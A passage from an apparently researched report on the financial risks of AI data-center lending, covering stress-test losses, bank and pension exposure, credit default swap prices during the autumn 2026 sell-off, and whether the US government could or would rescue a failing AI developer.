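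Suppose the vehicle still owes $24 billion to senior lenders and $6 billion to junior lenders when Anthropic stops paying, and the chips sell for $15 billion. The senior lenders take all $15 billion, and Broadcom pays them the remaining $9 billion. The junior lenders get nothing. Broadcom's promise carries the same wrong-way risk as other chipmakers' guarantees, and Hepp compares Broadcom to the bond insurers that guaranteed complex debt before 2008.

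In Hepp's test, permanent losses fall first on private-credit funds and funds that lend only to AI infrastructure. These funds get most of their money from pension plans and endowments. Insurers owned by private equity firms and, to a lesser extent, investors in business development companies would also bear some of the losses. Traditional insurers and pension funds that hold senior debt would have smaller permanent losses.

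When a pension plan that has promised fixed pensions loses money, the employer usually has to make up the shortfall rather than cut pensions, and for a public plan that means taxpayers. Workers with individual retirement accounts bear the loss themselves. A life insurer also owes its customers fixed sums whatever its investments earn, so its own capital absorbs the losses first. That capital cushion may be thinner than usual, because life insurers' leverage is historically high, according to Fan's summary of the Fed report.

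Business development companies face a second kind of AI risk from their loans to software companies, which total about $115 billion, or roughly a fifth of all their lending, according to BIS's *AI disruption in private credit* (2026). These borrowers could lose customers if AI does their products' work more cheaply, whereas data-center loans go bad if AI falls short of expectations. A fund that holds both kinds of loan is therefore partly hedged, but it could still lose on both if a cheap AI model replaced a lot of paid software and reduced demand for expensive computing. The BIS economists had seen no effect on the software loans by July. They thought low leverage and collateral might keep losses from spreading, though a few of the large funds lend to the same borrowers.

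### What the banks' $1 trillion means

The banks' exposure of close to $1 trillion covers large technology companies, data-center developers, special purpose vehicles, private-credit funds and utilities involved in AI finance. A loan to Microsoft and a loan to a half-built data center both count. "Exposure" often includes money a bank has promised to lend as well as money it has already lent.

Exposure is roughly what the banks would lose if every borrower failed and repaid nothing. To estimate its expected loss, a bank multiplies the exposure by the chance that the borrower will default and by the share of the money it would lose in a default. The table below does this for $1 trillion of loans. The total comes from the Fed, but the split between borrowers and all the percentages are invented.

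| Borrowers | Exposure | Expected loss in an ordinary year | Expected loss in an AI bust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large technology companies and utilities | $500 billion | $0.2 billion (0.1% default, 40% lost) | $10 billion (5% default, 40% lost) |
| Private-credit funds | $300 billion | $0.3 billion (1% default, 10% lost) | $15 billion (25% default, 20% lost) |
| Developers and special purpose vehicles | $200 billion | $1.2 billion (2% default, 30% lost) | $40 billion (50% default, 40% lost) |
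| Total | $1 trillion | $1.7 billion | $65 billion |

Even if half the developers defaulted, the banks in this example would lose 6.5 percent of their exposure. Most of that loss would come from the smallest group of borrowers, so the credit quality of the $1 trillion matters more than its size.

Banks pay for losses out of their capital, which is mostly their shareholders' money. In the Fed's 2025 stress test, 22 large banks took more than $550 billion of hypothetical losses and still had more capital than the rules required. *Leverage in the Financial Sector*, part of the Federal Reserve's May 2026 report, shows that banks' capital has since grown by one strict measure, the ratio of tangible common equity to tangible assets, which leaves out items such as goodwill that a bank couldn't use to cover losses. If banks somehow bore all $140 billion of Hepp's worst case, their losses would be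 about a quarter of those in the 2025 test.

That comparison makes the banks look somewhat safer than they are. The losses in the stress test came from a severe recession, with people defaulting on credit cards and mortgages. If an AI bust came with a recession, banks would take both kinds of losses at once. One bank could also have lent far more to developers than the average. But the Fed includes these loans in its annual stress tests, and in Hepp's map the banks are mostly senior lenders, who get paid before others.

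The banks' share of the debt could also rise during a bust. An earlier BIS note describes data-center vehicles' debt as "shadow borrowing" by the hyperscalers and says that banks support these vehicles with funding lines, which are promises to lend on request. If a vehicle's $2 billion loan from a private-credit fund came due during a bust and the fund refused to renew it, the vehicle could draw $2 billion from its bank to repay the fund. The fund would take no loss, and the bank would hold a $2 billion loan that a specialist lender didn't want.

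### One pension fund, four labels

An investor can hold many kinds of assets and still be making one large bet on AI. Hepp imagines an institution that owns shares in a hyperscaler, stakes in a data-center fund and in a private-credit fund that lends to neoclouds, and an investment in an insurer that holds infrastructure debt. A pension fund would normally report these under different headings, and a different manager might be responsible for each.

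Suppose a $10 billion pension fund has $1 billion in these four investments, and an AI developer that rents a lot of computing power goes bankrupt. The amounts and losses below are again invented.

| Label in the pension fund's reports | Amount invested | Why it loses money | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public shares: a hyperscaler | $600 million | It loses a large customer and has to pay on guarantees | $240 million |
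| Infrastructure: a data-center fund | $200 million | Its buildings lose their tenant | $140 million |
| Private credit: loans to neoclouds | $150 million | Neoclouds can't rent out their chips | $40 million |
| Insurance: an insurer's debt | $50 million | The insurer's data-center securities fall in value | $5 million |

The pension fund loses $425 million, or just over 4 percent of its assets. It can survive that, but the loss may surprise a board that thought it had four separate risks. If the investments were independent and each had a one-in-ten chance of a bad year, all four would do badly together only once in 10,000 years. That could happen once every ten years if they all depend on the same tenant.

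Hepp says that diversification still helps, because the four investments have different legal claims and some get paid before others. In the table, the hyperscaler's shares lose 40 percent and the insurer's debt only 10 percent. He advises investors to trace each investment to the customer whose money ultimately pays for it, and to check how firmly that customer is committed. A ten-year contract gives little protection if the customer can cancel after 90 days.

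### What outsiders can't see in private credit

An investor who tried to follow this advice would often lack the data. Hepp's $200 billion for private credit is his own estimate, since there is no observed total. He gives no total for suppliers' financing and guarantees because nobody can measure them reliably. The Fed acknowledges that private deals make it hard to know how much AI debt there is.

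Business development companies publish lists of their loans, but many private funds show theirs only to their own investors. Even a full list may not help much, because the borrower is often a special purpose vehicle whose name reveals little about its tenant, and the lease may be confidential. If three funds each list a different vehicle, an outsider may not realize that all three vehicles depend on the same AI developer.

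A bank that lends to a private-credit fund may likewise know the fund's loans well but not how much the same tenant owes to the fund's competitors. Regulators can ask banks for information that isn't public, but a loan from a private fund to a private vehicle may not involve a bank.

Private loans also rarely trade, so there is often no market price to show that they have lost value. Funds estimate the value themselves, usually every few months. If the estimate lags behind a fall in value, investors who withdraw can shift losses to those who stay. Suppose ten investors each have $100 million in a fund that reports a value of $1 billion, but its loans are worth only $900 million. Two of them withdraw $100 million each at the reported value. The other eight are left with $700 million, or $87.5 million each. They would have had $90 million each if the fund had reported the true value. Many business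 development companies cap withdrawals, which limits this effect but can also keep investors from getting money they need.

Because private credit lenders mostly don't depend on short-term funding, Hepp expects their losses to appear slowly, through refinancing problems, delayed projects, restructurings and lower valuations. A year of low reported losses would therefore be weak evidence that the loans were sound.

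Investors and regulators have only estimates of how much private credit depends on AI, and little information about which borrowers share a tenant. The Bank of England is trying to fill some of these gaps with an exploratory exercise on private markets, which covers more than AI. It plans an update in early 2027 and a full report in the second quarter, according to EconoTimes.

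## What the market falls of autumn 2026 showed

AI shares fell hard between early October and early December 2026, which partly tested some of these arguments. In its October 2025 blog post, the Bank of England had described several ways such a fall could damage the wider financial system.

One risk was hidden borrowing. In March 2021 Archegos Capital Management, an investment firm that had bet on technology shares with borrowed money, could not meet its margin calls, which are lenders' demands for more cash when an investment loses value, and its banks took large losses. Another risk was a sharp move in commodity prices. Data centers need 20 to 40 tonnes of copper per megawatt of capacity, or 4,000 to 8,000 tonnes for a 200-megawatt campus, so a sudden change in building plans could move the copper price. In 2022 margin calls on nickel contracts grew so large that the London Metal Exchange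 had to suspend trading in them.

The post also covered two better-known channels. Companies might invest less and households spend less, which would slow the American economy. Banks could also lose money on loans to AI companies or to the private-credit funds that lend to them. The Bank's staff thought a fall would not necessarily do severe damage, because until 2025 the boom had mostly involved shares. But AI companies have borrowed far more since then.

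### Two months of falling prices

The Nasdaq Composite, a technology-heavy share index, closed at a record on 6 October. On 14 October, bonds issued by the neocloud CoreWeave fell for a second day, which pushed their yields above 15 percent, and the company's shares lost about 15.5 percent. Phillips and Peck (2026), in *AI tremors felt in corporate bond market*, could not identify the cause but pointed to interest rates. September inflation had been higher than expected, and the ten-year Treasury yield briefly went above 5.30 percent on the morning of 14 October. CoreWeave's chief executive, Michael Intrator, told his staff that the market sometimes "misunderstands and acts irrationally".

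The worst day was 5 November, when the Nasdaq fell 5.5 percent, its biggest one-day drop since April 2025. *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months* (Stanciuc, 2026) put the close at 24,315, nearly 12 percent below the October record. The PHLX Semiconductor index, which tracks chip companies, fell 12 percent.

The main reason analysts gave was that the Democrats had just won the midterm elections, including many governorships, and investors expected them to slow data center construction. UBS analysts estimated that construction pauses could put about 30 percent of the US capacity expected in 2028 at risk, according to a Reuters story in The Straits Times, *Blue tsunami wipes out US$2.5 trillion from Nasdaq* (2026). The story also mentions higher interest rates and doubts about whether AI spending would pay off.

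Shares of the data-center operators Applied Digital, Cipher Digital and IREN each fell more than 14 percent that day, even though a construction freeze by itself should help owners of finished data centers, because tenants would have fewer alternatives. Perhaps much of the companies' value lies in sites they haven't built yet, or investors were more worried about demand and funding than the talk of elections suggests.

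The chip index fell more than 10 percent in both October and November, the first time since 2008 that it had done so two months in a row. Over the two months it lost about a quarter of its value, according to Ehsan's *Chip Stocks Just Fell More Than 10% for a Second Straight Month* (2026). It recovered to 10,000 points on 3 December but fell 6.4 percent the next day, according to Ehsan's *Chip Stocks Plunge as the SOX Falls 6.4%* (2026). The Nasdaq fell 2.4 percent on 4 December to 24,187, slightly below its 5 November close.

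This time the news was about demand. OpenAI had ended November with annualized revenue of about $50 billion, roughly the same as two months earlier and nearly 20 percent below its internal fourth-quarter target, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks sink as AI sell-off deepens on OpenAI revenue worries* (2026). Nvidia, meanwhile, was late with its quarterly filing and had found serious weaknesses in its internal controls, and senators had questioned its chief executive the day before about chips smuggled to China.

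The OpenAI news matters more for Schmid's question than the election did. OpenAI's revenue is supposed to pay for much of the computing capacity that other companies are borrowing to build. Oracle, which is building data centers for OpenAI, fell to its lowest share price in more than three years. Anthropic, OpenAI's main rival, rose more than 4 percent to a record on the same day, according to China's *National Business Daily* (2026). If customers are only moving from one developer to another, total demand for computing may hold up, but that doesn't help a company whose data centers are built for the developer losing customers.

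These falls also followed large gains. On 2 December the chip index was still 35.9 percent higher than at the end of 2025, according to EconoTimes' *PHLX Semiconductor Sector Index Retains 35.9% 2026 Gain After Dec. 2 Drop* (2026). The falls hurt people who had borrowed to invest in September, while those who had invested in January were still well ahead.

### How to read the price of default insurance

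Lenders can protect themselves with a credit default swap, a contract that pays out if a borrower defaults. Traders quote its yearly price in basis points, or hundredths of a percentage point. Five-year swaps on CoreWeave reached a record 1,267.9 basis points on 5 November, so insuring $100 of its debt cost about $12.70 a year. In late November Furman put the price at about 12 percent for CoreWeave and 3 percent for Oracle.

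A simple formula turns these prices into rough odds:

yearly chance of default ≈ yearly price of insurance / share of the loan lost in a default

An investor who is paid $3 a year to insure $100 of Oracle's debt would owe $60 if Oracle defaulted and its lenders lost 60 percent of their money. Twenty years of payments would cover that, so the investor breaks even if the chance of default is one in 20, or 5 percent, a year. The table repeats the calculation for other companies, assuming the same 60 percent loss. The Intel price is a record from 5 November.

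| Borrower | Yearly price of insurance | Implied chance of default in a year | Implied chance over five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoreWeave | 12 percent | 20 percent | 67 percent |
| Oracle | 3 percent | 5 percent | 23 percent |
| Intel | 1.5 percent | 2.5 percent | 12 percent |

The five-year figures are based on the chance of surviving all five years. For CoreWeave, that is 0.8 to the fifth power, or about 33 percent, which leaves a 67 percent chance of default. *CoreWeave (NASDAQ: CRWV) Credit Default Swaps Signal 68% Default Risk* (Prior, 2026) gives a similar figure, based on a record credit default swap spread of 1,314 basis points on 25 November.

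A two-in-three chance that CoreWeave will fail by 2031 is probably too high an estimate. The sellers of this insurance charge extra for taking the risk, and they charge more when the payout is likely to come in a bust, when their other investments would be falling too. If 4 of CoreWeave's 12 percentage points were this kind of compensation, the remaining 8 would imply a yearly chance of default of about 13 percent. Heavy demand can also push up the price even if nobody thinks default has become more likely. In October, Dimauro (2026) reported in *The cost of insuring against AI company defaults spikes* that investors were buying up protection against CoreWeave and Oracle.

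The 60 percent loss is also an assumption. Many of CoreWeave's lenders have first claim on its chips, so its unsecured lenders could lose more than that in a default. The same insurance price would imply a 15 percent yearly chance of default if they lost 80 percent, and a 30 percent chance if they lost 40 percent.

Furman reports that CoreWeave's unsecured bonds, issued at 9.6 percent interest, now yield about 15 percent. Treasuries yield about 5 percent, so investors get about 10 percentage points a year for the risk, which is close to the price of the insurance. According to Prior, CoreWeave's bonds maturing in 2031 yield roughly 18 percent. These prices suggest that lenders are not counting on anyone to rescue CoreWeave.

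There is much less evidence on Nvidia. The Next Web reported in August that the price of insuring Nvidia's debt had reached record levels after $750 billion of AI deals, but it gave no figure, and even a record price can be low for such a profitable company.

Opinion in this market also changes quickly. In June 2026 Applied Digital borrowed $1.59 billion at 7 percent for a data center that CoreWeave would use, down from 10 percent for similar borrowing the previous November (Stan, 2026, *CoreWeave borrowing costs drop from 10% to 7% in six months*). Four months later, in October, investors were demanding 15 percent on CoreWeave's own bonds. The two kinds of debt aren't strictly comparable, because the Applied Digital bonds paid for one particular building, but the June prices were still a poor forecast of October's.

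### The loan that CoreWeave could still get

In early December, when the price of insuring its debt was near a record, CoreWeave borrowed $4.35 billion for six years. Investors placed orders for more than $10 billion, according to the Chinese finance site 金融界's *认购订单超100亿美元！CoreWeave(CRWV.US)完成43.5亿美元贷款* (2026). The interest rate was 3 percentage points above the benchmark rate, a quarter of a point lower than in early discussions. Prior reported that before the sale, banks had expected a yield of 7 to 7.5 percent.

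CoreWeave has a junk credit rating, but this loan is rated investment grade. A special purpose vehicle borrowed the money against the chips that CoreWeave is installing to fulfill a contract with Meta, so lenders were relying mainly on Meta's promise to pay. At the yields Prior gives, investors would want about $180 million a year to lend $1 billion against CoreWeave's general promise to repay, and $70 million to $75 million a year to lend it against the chips and the Meta contract.

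So lenders were still lending to AI companies, even to the one they worried about most. They were choosing carefully, which is consistent with Furman's argument about wary lenders. But the deal does not help the owners of CoreWeave's unsecured bonds. Each loan of this kind gives another lender first claim on more chips and another customer's payments, which leaves less for the bondholders if the company fails.

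CoreWeave needs the money because it is growing very fast at a loss. In the third quarter it lost $709 million on revenue of $3.66 billion, which was up 168 percent from a year earlier. Interest cost it $846 million, or 23 percent of revenue. It has $132.5 billion of contracted future business, which should be plenty if the customers pay and CoreWeave can keep borrowing until they do.

### How far the trouble spread

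The fall of 5 November reached beyond AI shares. The S&P 500, an index of 500 large American companies, lost 4.4 percent that day. In October 2025, according to the Bank of England, 30 AI-related companies made up about 44 percent of its value. If that proportion still roughly held and everything else in the index had stayed flat, those companies would have had to fall by 10 percent on average. Even Nvidia fell by only 9 percent, and Amazon and Alphabet by 2.2 percent each, so many other companies must have fallen too. Some of the wider fall may have been a reaction to the election, which affected far more than data centers.

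This was much less evident on 4 December. The S&P 500 was down 1.5 percent an hour before the close, although more of its companies had risen than fallen, according to Associated Press' *Drops for Nvidia and other AI stocks erase Wall Street's gain* (2026). Homebuilders' shares rose because a weak jobs report had lowered bond yields, which tends to bring down mortgage rates. Shares in the supermarket chain Kroger and the cosmetics retailer Ulta rose after the companies reported better profits than analysts expected.

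The Reuters account of 5 November describes no fund collapsing because of hidden borrowing, as Archegos did. This is mildly encouraging, given how much hedge funds had borrowed. But a fund can lose a lot of money weeks before the public hears about it, and some of the selling may have been forced. There was no sign of a commodities crisis like the one in nickel. Oil prices fell on 4 December, but Xinhua attributed this to rising American supplies.

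The economic evidence is mixed and very early. American employers cut a net 6,000 jobs in November, when economists had expected them to add around 90,000. That could be a first sign of companies pulling back. But James Knightley, an economist at the bank ING, called construction and manufacturing "the only real areas of encouragement" in the report, and a halt to data-center building would have hit construction workers early. Consumer sentiment was also still improving, according to a University of Michigan survey. Encouraging construction figures and improving sentiment would both be odd if an AI bust had already reached the wider economy, but one month of data is too little to be sure.

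The credit channel showed the most strain, mainly among AI borrowers. The average junk bond yield reached 8.41 percent in mid-October, the highest in 18 months, according to EconoTimes' *CoreWeave's High-Yield Bond Yield Reaches 15% as Borrowing Costs Rise* (2026). Companies outside AI with poor credit ratings would have had to pay more too. But much of the increase seems to have come from Treasury yields, which had also risen a lot. According to Fan's summary of the Fed's November report, the extra yield on junk bonds over Treasuries had risen only slightly since the spring, and the extra yield on investment-grade bonds was almost unchanged.

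Banks had little trouble raising money. In the same summary, pressure on bank deposits was far below its 2022 peak. Business development companies were in worse shape. Their share prices were falling, and more investors were trying to leave than to join. These problems may have as much to do with the companies' loans to software companies as with data centers.

The reassuring evidence from the Fed stops on 28 October, so it covers the first CoreWeave scare but not the worst day for shares, the OpenAI news or Nvidia's troubles. The big order book for CoreWeave's December loan suggests that investors had not stopped lending since then, but a single loan with Meta behind it is weak evidence of whether a small manufacturer could borrow from a private-credit fund.

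Some building plans slipped. Nebius, another neocloud, cut its outlook for 2026 after delays by its partners, and Microsoft was monitoring some data-center projects run by Nebius, IREN and Nscale more closely. Firmus, an Australian data-center operator backed by Nvidia, put off selling shares to the public. On 5 November some analysts wondered whether Anthropic would have to postpone its own share sale, but a month later its shares were trading at a record. The UBS figure of 30 percent is an estimate of what could go wrong by 2028, not a count of canceled projects.

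### What the Fed's contacts were afraid of

The Fed's November report also included a survey of risks to the financial system. New York Fed staff gather these views as part of their regular contact with the markets, according to the Federal Reserve's *Near-Term Risks to the Financial System*. In September and October, they asked 23 people at banks, brokers, investment funds and advisory firms. Lichtenberg reported that 87 percent named AI as a notable risk, up from 50 percent in May. The second most cited risk was a broad fall in the prices of risky assets, at 52 percent.

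The 87 percent is 20 of the 23 people surveyed. The survey measures how many people named a risk, not how likely they think it is. Someone who sees a 5 percent chance of an AI crisis counts the same as someone who sees a 50 percent chance, and both can name other risks too. Respondents also read the same news and talk to each other, so their 20 answers are not independent evidence.

People named AI most often, but according to Fan they thought cyberattacks and unsustainable government debt could have the worst consequences. Those two risks each came up in 43 percent of answers, half as often as AI, according to a summary by the Hong Kong outlet Now Finance (2026). The rise since May is still striking, and most of it can't be a reaction to the sell-off, because the survey ended before the midterm elections and before Nvidia's boss resigned.

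### A test without a default

Chip companies lost a quarter of their value in two months, but banks and highly rated companies could still borrow. No major AI borrower is known to have defaulted by early December, so the autumn is decent evidence about what a rapid fall in AI shares does on its own. It counts against the view that such a fall would be enough to freeze lending.

The market falls of autumn 2026 are much weaker evidence about Schmid's circle, because a fall in share prices doesn't require anyone to pay on a guarantee. The falls didn't force lenders to find out whether Nvidia's and Broadcom's guarantees are as reliable as they look, or what a warehouse full of used chips is worth, as they would if a large tenant stopped paying rent.

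Two months is also a short time for a credit problem to develop. The Nasdaq peaked in March 2000, and WorldCom did not fail until July 2002.

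## Whether the government would rescue an AI company

The clearest official statement that the government would not rescue AI companies came in November 2025, after OpenAI's finance chief seemed to ask for a federal guarantee.

### The word "backstop"

On 5 November 2025, Sarah Friar, OpenAI's chief financial officer, told a Wall Street Journal conference that the government could provide "the backstop, the guarantee" that would allow the financing of AI chips. When the interviewer asked whether she meant a federal backstop for chip investment, she replied "Exactly," according to a letter to OpenAI from Senator Warren (2026), the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee.

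Such a guarantee would be in writing rather than implicit. With it, a bank could lend OpenAI money for chips and collect from the Treasury if OpenAI didn't repay.

Friar soon withdrew the remark, writing on LinkedIn that OpenAI was "not seeking a government backstop for our infrastructure commitments" (Tangermann, *No Bailouts*). The next day Sam Altman, the chief executive, wrote in a post, "We do not have or want government guarantees for OpenAI data centers" (quoted in Bloomberg, *Altman Says OpenAI Doesn’t Want a Government Bailout for AI*, 2025). He also said OpenAI was not trying to become too big to fail, and that if it did fail, other companies would serve its customers.

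Altman also had to explain a remark. In a podcast interview released the day Friar spoke, he had said he expected the government to end up as AI's insurer of last resort. He later said he had been thinking of disasters such as a huge AI-assisted cyberattack, not of data centers that lose money.

OpenAI had already asked for government support in writing, as Warren's letter documents. In March 2025 it asked the White House for tax credits, loans and other help for companies building AI infrastructure. In October it asked the government to extend the 35 percent tax credit for chip factories to AI data centers, which could be worth up to $3.5 billion on a $10 billion project. It also suggested grants, loans and loan guarantees for American manufacturers, including makers of power grid equipment.

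A loan guarantee repays the lenders if a data center project fails, whereas a tax credit only makes the data center cheaper. Warren noticed that Altman had turned down guarantees for OpenAI's own data centers but had not rejected guarantees for the whole AI industry, which would also benefit OpenAI.

David Sacks, then President Trump's adviser on AI, replied to Friar on 6 November that there would be "no federal bailout for AI". The country had at least five leading developers, he wrote, and if one failed, others would take its place. According to The Blaze, he added that he didn't think anyone had asked for a bailout. Bloomberg's *Trump Administration Rules Out AI Backstop Amid OpenAI Uproar* (2025) reported that unnamed officials said the next day that a backstop was not on the table.

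Later that month Sacks pointed out that AI investment accounted for half of the country's economic growth and wrote that the country "can't afford to go backwards". The People United's *No Bailouts for the AI Billionaires*, a campaign page, treats this as a sign that he would support a rescue. Sacks didn't mention one, and a government can encourage investment without repaying anyone's debts. But the economy's dependence on an industry is the usual reason for a rescue, and he cited it less than three weeks after ruling one out.

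### Washington in 2026

By June 2026 Sacks had left his post, and Trump was discussing whether the public should own part of the AI companies. Ma (2026) reports in *Former AI czar calls Sanders’ proposal for government equity a ‘stupidity tax’* that Trump said he would meet the companies about a "partnership" in which Americans might receive dividends. Under the plan being discussed, the companies would hand over shares voluntarily. A bill from Senator Bernie Sanders would give the government half of each large AI company and let it block harmful decisions. Sacks opposed both ideas and warned of a "corporate-government fusion".

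Under both plans, the companies would give something to the public, so neither is a rescue. But public ownership could make a later rescue more likely. If every household received a yearly AI dividend, a bankruptcy would end it, and politicians would face pressure to save the company. A bankruptcy would also probably make taxpayers' shares worthless.

On 21 October, two weeks before the worst day of the autumn sell-off, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent dismissed the idea that the AI boom posed "systemic" risks (Ruberry 2026, *US Treasury Secretary Bessent dismisses AI bubble fears*). An official who sees no systemic risk has no reason to plan a rescue, but he could change his mind quickly in a panic.

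Many Democrats want their party to rule out a rescue now. Senator Elizabeth Warren warned in November 2025 that companies might "take on enough debt, make enough risky bets, and then demand a taxpayer bailout", in the Senate Banking Committee's *Warren Presses Trump Administration on Plans to Prop Up OpenAI* (2025). Raw America (2026) reports that Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez again opposed an AI bailout after the 2026 midterms, objecting to public money for corporations while Americans were being denied healthcare.

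On 20 November the Revolving Door Project, a campaign group, asked Democrats to reject public funds for the AI industry under any circumstances (*RDP Calls for Closing the Door to Any Possibility of AI Bailout*, 2026). In August two of its members, Hauser and Gyauch-Lewis, had argued in *An AI Bailout Will Be a ‘Which Side Are You On’ Moment* (2026) that if AI collapsed, Democrats could build a lasting majority, but only if they refused to help the industry's leaders. A rescue that needed a new law would now be harder to pass because the Democrats won the midterms.

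Four days later, Common Dreams' *‘Too Big to Fail’?* (2026) reported that critics considered Trump's part in restoring Jensen Huang as Nvidia's chief executive the first government bailout of the AI industry. Nvidia's shares rose sharply on the news. But "bailout" is the wrong word, because no public money reached Nvidia or its lenders. The episode is better evidence that this president will intervene in a single AI company's affairs.

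Lenders may not believe any of these promises, because they know a government's incentives change when a big company gets into trouble. While every company is paying its bills, the government has good reason to rule out rescues, since lenders who believe it will be more careful. Once a big company is about to fail, the careless loans have already been made, and a rescue may look cheaper than the damage. Economists call this time inconsistency. Limits written into law are more convincing, because an official has to get around them or persuade Congress to change them.

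### Would an AI company be worth rescuing?

Furman estimates that the end of the boom would take only about half a percentage point off growth in the first year, so the number of companies that depend on a big developer is a better argument for expecting a rescue than lost growth. When Warren wrote in January 2026, OpenAI had promised to spend about $1.4 trillion over eight years, including $300 billion at Oracle and $250 billion at Microsoft. Its partners had borrowed almost $100 billion to build data centers for it. Rescuing OpenAI would therefore also rescue many of its suppliers and their lenders.

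Competition with China is another common argument for a rescue. In Patterson and Mallaby's Council on Foreign Relations podcast, *Could the AI Debt Problem Create the Next Financial Crisis?*, Mallaby points out that the Trump administration says it wants to win the AI race with China. If American developers ran out of money for research, Chinese ones might catch up. However, a bankrupt developer's models and computers would still exist, and the government can already block their sale to a foreign buyer on national security grounds. It could also pay American companies directly for the research it wanted, which repaying old data center loans wouldn't produce.

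The government also uses AI models, and AI Now Institute's *Reject the Bailout for AI Firms* lists faster government adoption among the ways Washington is supporting the industry. An agency that had built its daily work around one model would be in trouble if the model suddenly went offline. But it would need the service only until it could switch to another, and the government could pay a bankrupt supplier's running costs for six months for much less than it would cost to take over the company's debts.

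Sacks's reply, that others will take a failed company's place, is strongest when a developer fails because its customers have moved to rivals. The rivals then need more computing power and may take over its data centers. OpenAI's disappointing revenue at the end of November, on a day when Anthropic's shares rose, slightly resembles this case. The reply is weaker if customers are giving up on AI or every developer loses its funding at once. The surviving developers would then have no use for more data centers and no money to rent them.

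### Does the public already carry the risk?

Sarah Myers West, who helps lead the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, thinks people debating a future rescue are missing one that has "arguably" already begun. In her *Prepared Testimony and Statement for the Record* to the Senate Banking Committee in June 2026, she cited a $1 billion federal loan to restart the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, which will power Microsoft data centers. She also cited federal land for data centers, $1 billion of AI funding in a 2025 budget law, and government help selling AI abroad.

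These measures lower the industry's costs, but most of them would do little to help lenders in a bust. The nuclear loan comes closest to a guarantee, since taxpayers could lose money if the plant's owner didn't repay it. But the loan is for $1 billion, while the four largest builders plan to spend more than $700 billion in 2026.

Myers West's stronger argument is that people's savings are at risk. State pension plans in New York and Pennsylvania, for example, have invested in a $7 billion Blue Owl fund that lent money for Meta's Hyperion data center. She also cites an estimate from *After the AI Crash* (2026), a Vanderbilt University report, that a bust could wipe out more than $20 trillion of household wealth. That is well above the $10 trillion to $14 trillion in Hepp's stress test. She argues that electricity customers are already paying more, because wholesale prices near some data centers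 have risen by as much as 267 percent in five years.

An AI bust can therefore hurt workers through their pension funds even if Congress spends nothing on it. But a pension fund losing money on a risky investment is a different problem from the government repaying the fund. Rescuing AI companies would protect some pensions, but it would also protect the shares of much richer people. Protecting pensioners by helping them directly would cost less.

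### What the law allows

The Fed can make emergency loans to companies other than banks under section 13(3) of the Federal Reserve Act. It used this power in September 2008 to lend the insurer AIG up to $85 billion. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 banned such loans to single companies. The Fed must now lend through a program open to many borrowers, and the Treasury secretary must approve it. The borrowers must be solvent, and the Fed must take enough collateral to protect taxpayers. Under a Fed rule from 2015, at least five companies must be eligible, and the program can't be a way to save particular companies from bankruptcy.

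An emergency loan to OpenAI alone would break these rules, but a program for all highly rated companies might not. In March 2020, early in the pandemic, the Fed announced that it would buy corporate bonds. Companies' borrowing costs fell before the Fed had bought any, and it ended up holding only about $14 billion of bonds and bond funds. It bought the bonds of Apple and other large companies in many industries. A similar program could help Meta or Microsoft borrow during an AI bust. It would help CoreWeave much less, because the 2020 program was mainly for companies with investment-grade ratings.

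Dodd-Frank also lets the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation take over a large financial company and wind it down, much as Hoenig wanted. Shareholders and unsecured lenders take losses, and the managers responsible for the failure lose their jobs. A company generally counts as financial only if at least 85 percent of its revenue comes from financial activities. A large lender to data centers might meet that test, but a company that sells AI subscriptions wouldn't.

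An AI developer that couldn't pay its debts would normally file for bankruptcy under Chapter 11, which lets a company keep operating while a court handles its creditors' claims. Lenders have to stop collecting. The company can take out new loans, which the court can order to be repaid before old ones. It can also sell its business and drop contracts it no longer wants.

That last power matters a great deal for data centers. Suppose a bankrupt developer drops a lease with 15 years left at $1 billion a year. The landlord loses $15 billion of promised rent, but bankruptcy law lets it claim future rent for only 15 percent of the remaining term, or $2.25 billion. If unsecured creditors get 40 cents on the dollar, the landlord receives $900 million and gets the empty building back. The limit applies to leases of buildings, not to contracts for computing power. It generally doesn't protect a solvent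 company that has guaranteed the lease, so a chipmaker that guaranteed a customer's lease might have to pay much more than the bankrupt customer.

Congress could pass a law to rescue any company, though perhaps not quickly. In September 2008 the House of Representatives rejected a $700 billion rescue fund for the financial system. Share prices plunged, and the House passed a revised bill four days later.

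The administration can sometimes buy shares without a new law. In August 2025 it acquired about 10 percent of the chipmaker Intel for $8.9 billion, using money it had already awarded to the company under chip subsidy programs. In *Trump eyes public stake in $850bn OpenAI as Sanders wants 50%*, Stan (2026) reports a later stake in IBM but finds no clear legal mechanism for taking one in OpenAI. Unpaid grants as large as Intel's are rare, and $8.9 billion would be little help to a company with more than $1 trillion of commitments.

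| Method | Who has to agree | Could it save one failing AI developer? |
|---|---|---|
| Fed emergency lending | The Fed and the Treasury secretary | No, but a broad program could help stronger companies |
| Dodd-Frank wind-down | The Fed, the FDIC and the Treasury secretary | No, it covers financial companies and closes them |
| Chapter 11 bankruptcy | A court, with a say for creditors | It could save the business, but rarely the shareholders |
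| New law | Congress and the president | Yes |
| Share purchase | The administration, if it already has the money | Possibly, on a small scale |

### Four earlier failures

Congress has rescued an industrial company before. In 1979 the carmaker Chrysler was running out of cash, and Congress agreed to guarantee up to $1.5 billion of its loans. In return, its workers, banks and suppliers had to make concessions, and the government received the right to buy shares at a fixed price. Chrysler repaid the loans years early but needed another rescue in 2008, under different owners.

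| Company | Public support | What happened to shareholders | Result for taxpayers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chrysler, 1979 | Up to $1.5 billion of loan guarantees | Kept their shares | Gain of about $300 million |
| WorldCom, 2002 | None | Lost everything | No rescue money at risk |
| AIG, 2008 | Up to $182 billion | Lost about four-fifths of the company | Gain of about $23 billion |
| General Motors, 2009 | About $50 billion | Lost everything | Loss of about $11 billion |

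AIG had sold large banks insurance on mortgage securities and couldn't pay when the securities lost value. The Fed's money let AIG pay the banks in full. Nvidia and Broadcom have also promised to cover other companies' losses, but they have large profits to pay from. If one of them ran out of money, the danger to the financial system would depend on how much the data centers' lenders had themselves borrowed.

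General Motors filed for bankruptcy on 1 June 2009 and went through it with government money. Forty days later, a new company, mostly owned by the government, was running GM's best parts. Supporters of the rescue argued that no private lender would have financed such a large bankruptcy so soon after the financial crisis, and that without government money GM and its suppliers would have had to shut factories and lay off huge numbers of people. An AI developer employs far fewer people, so jobs would be a weaker argument for saving it.

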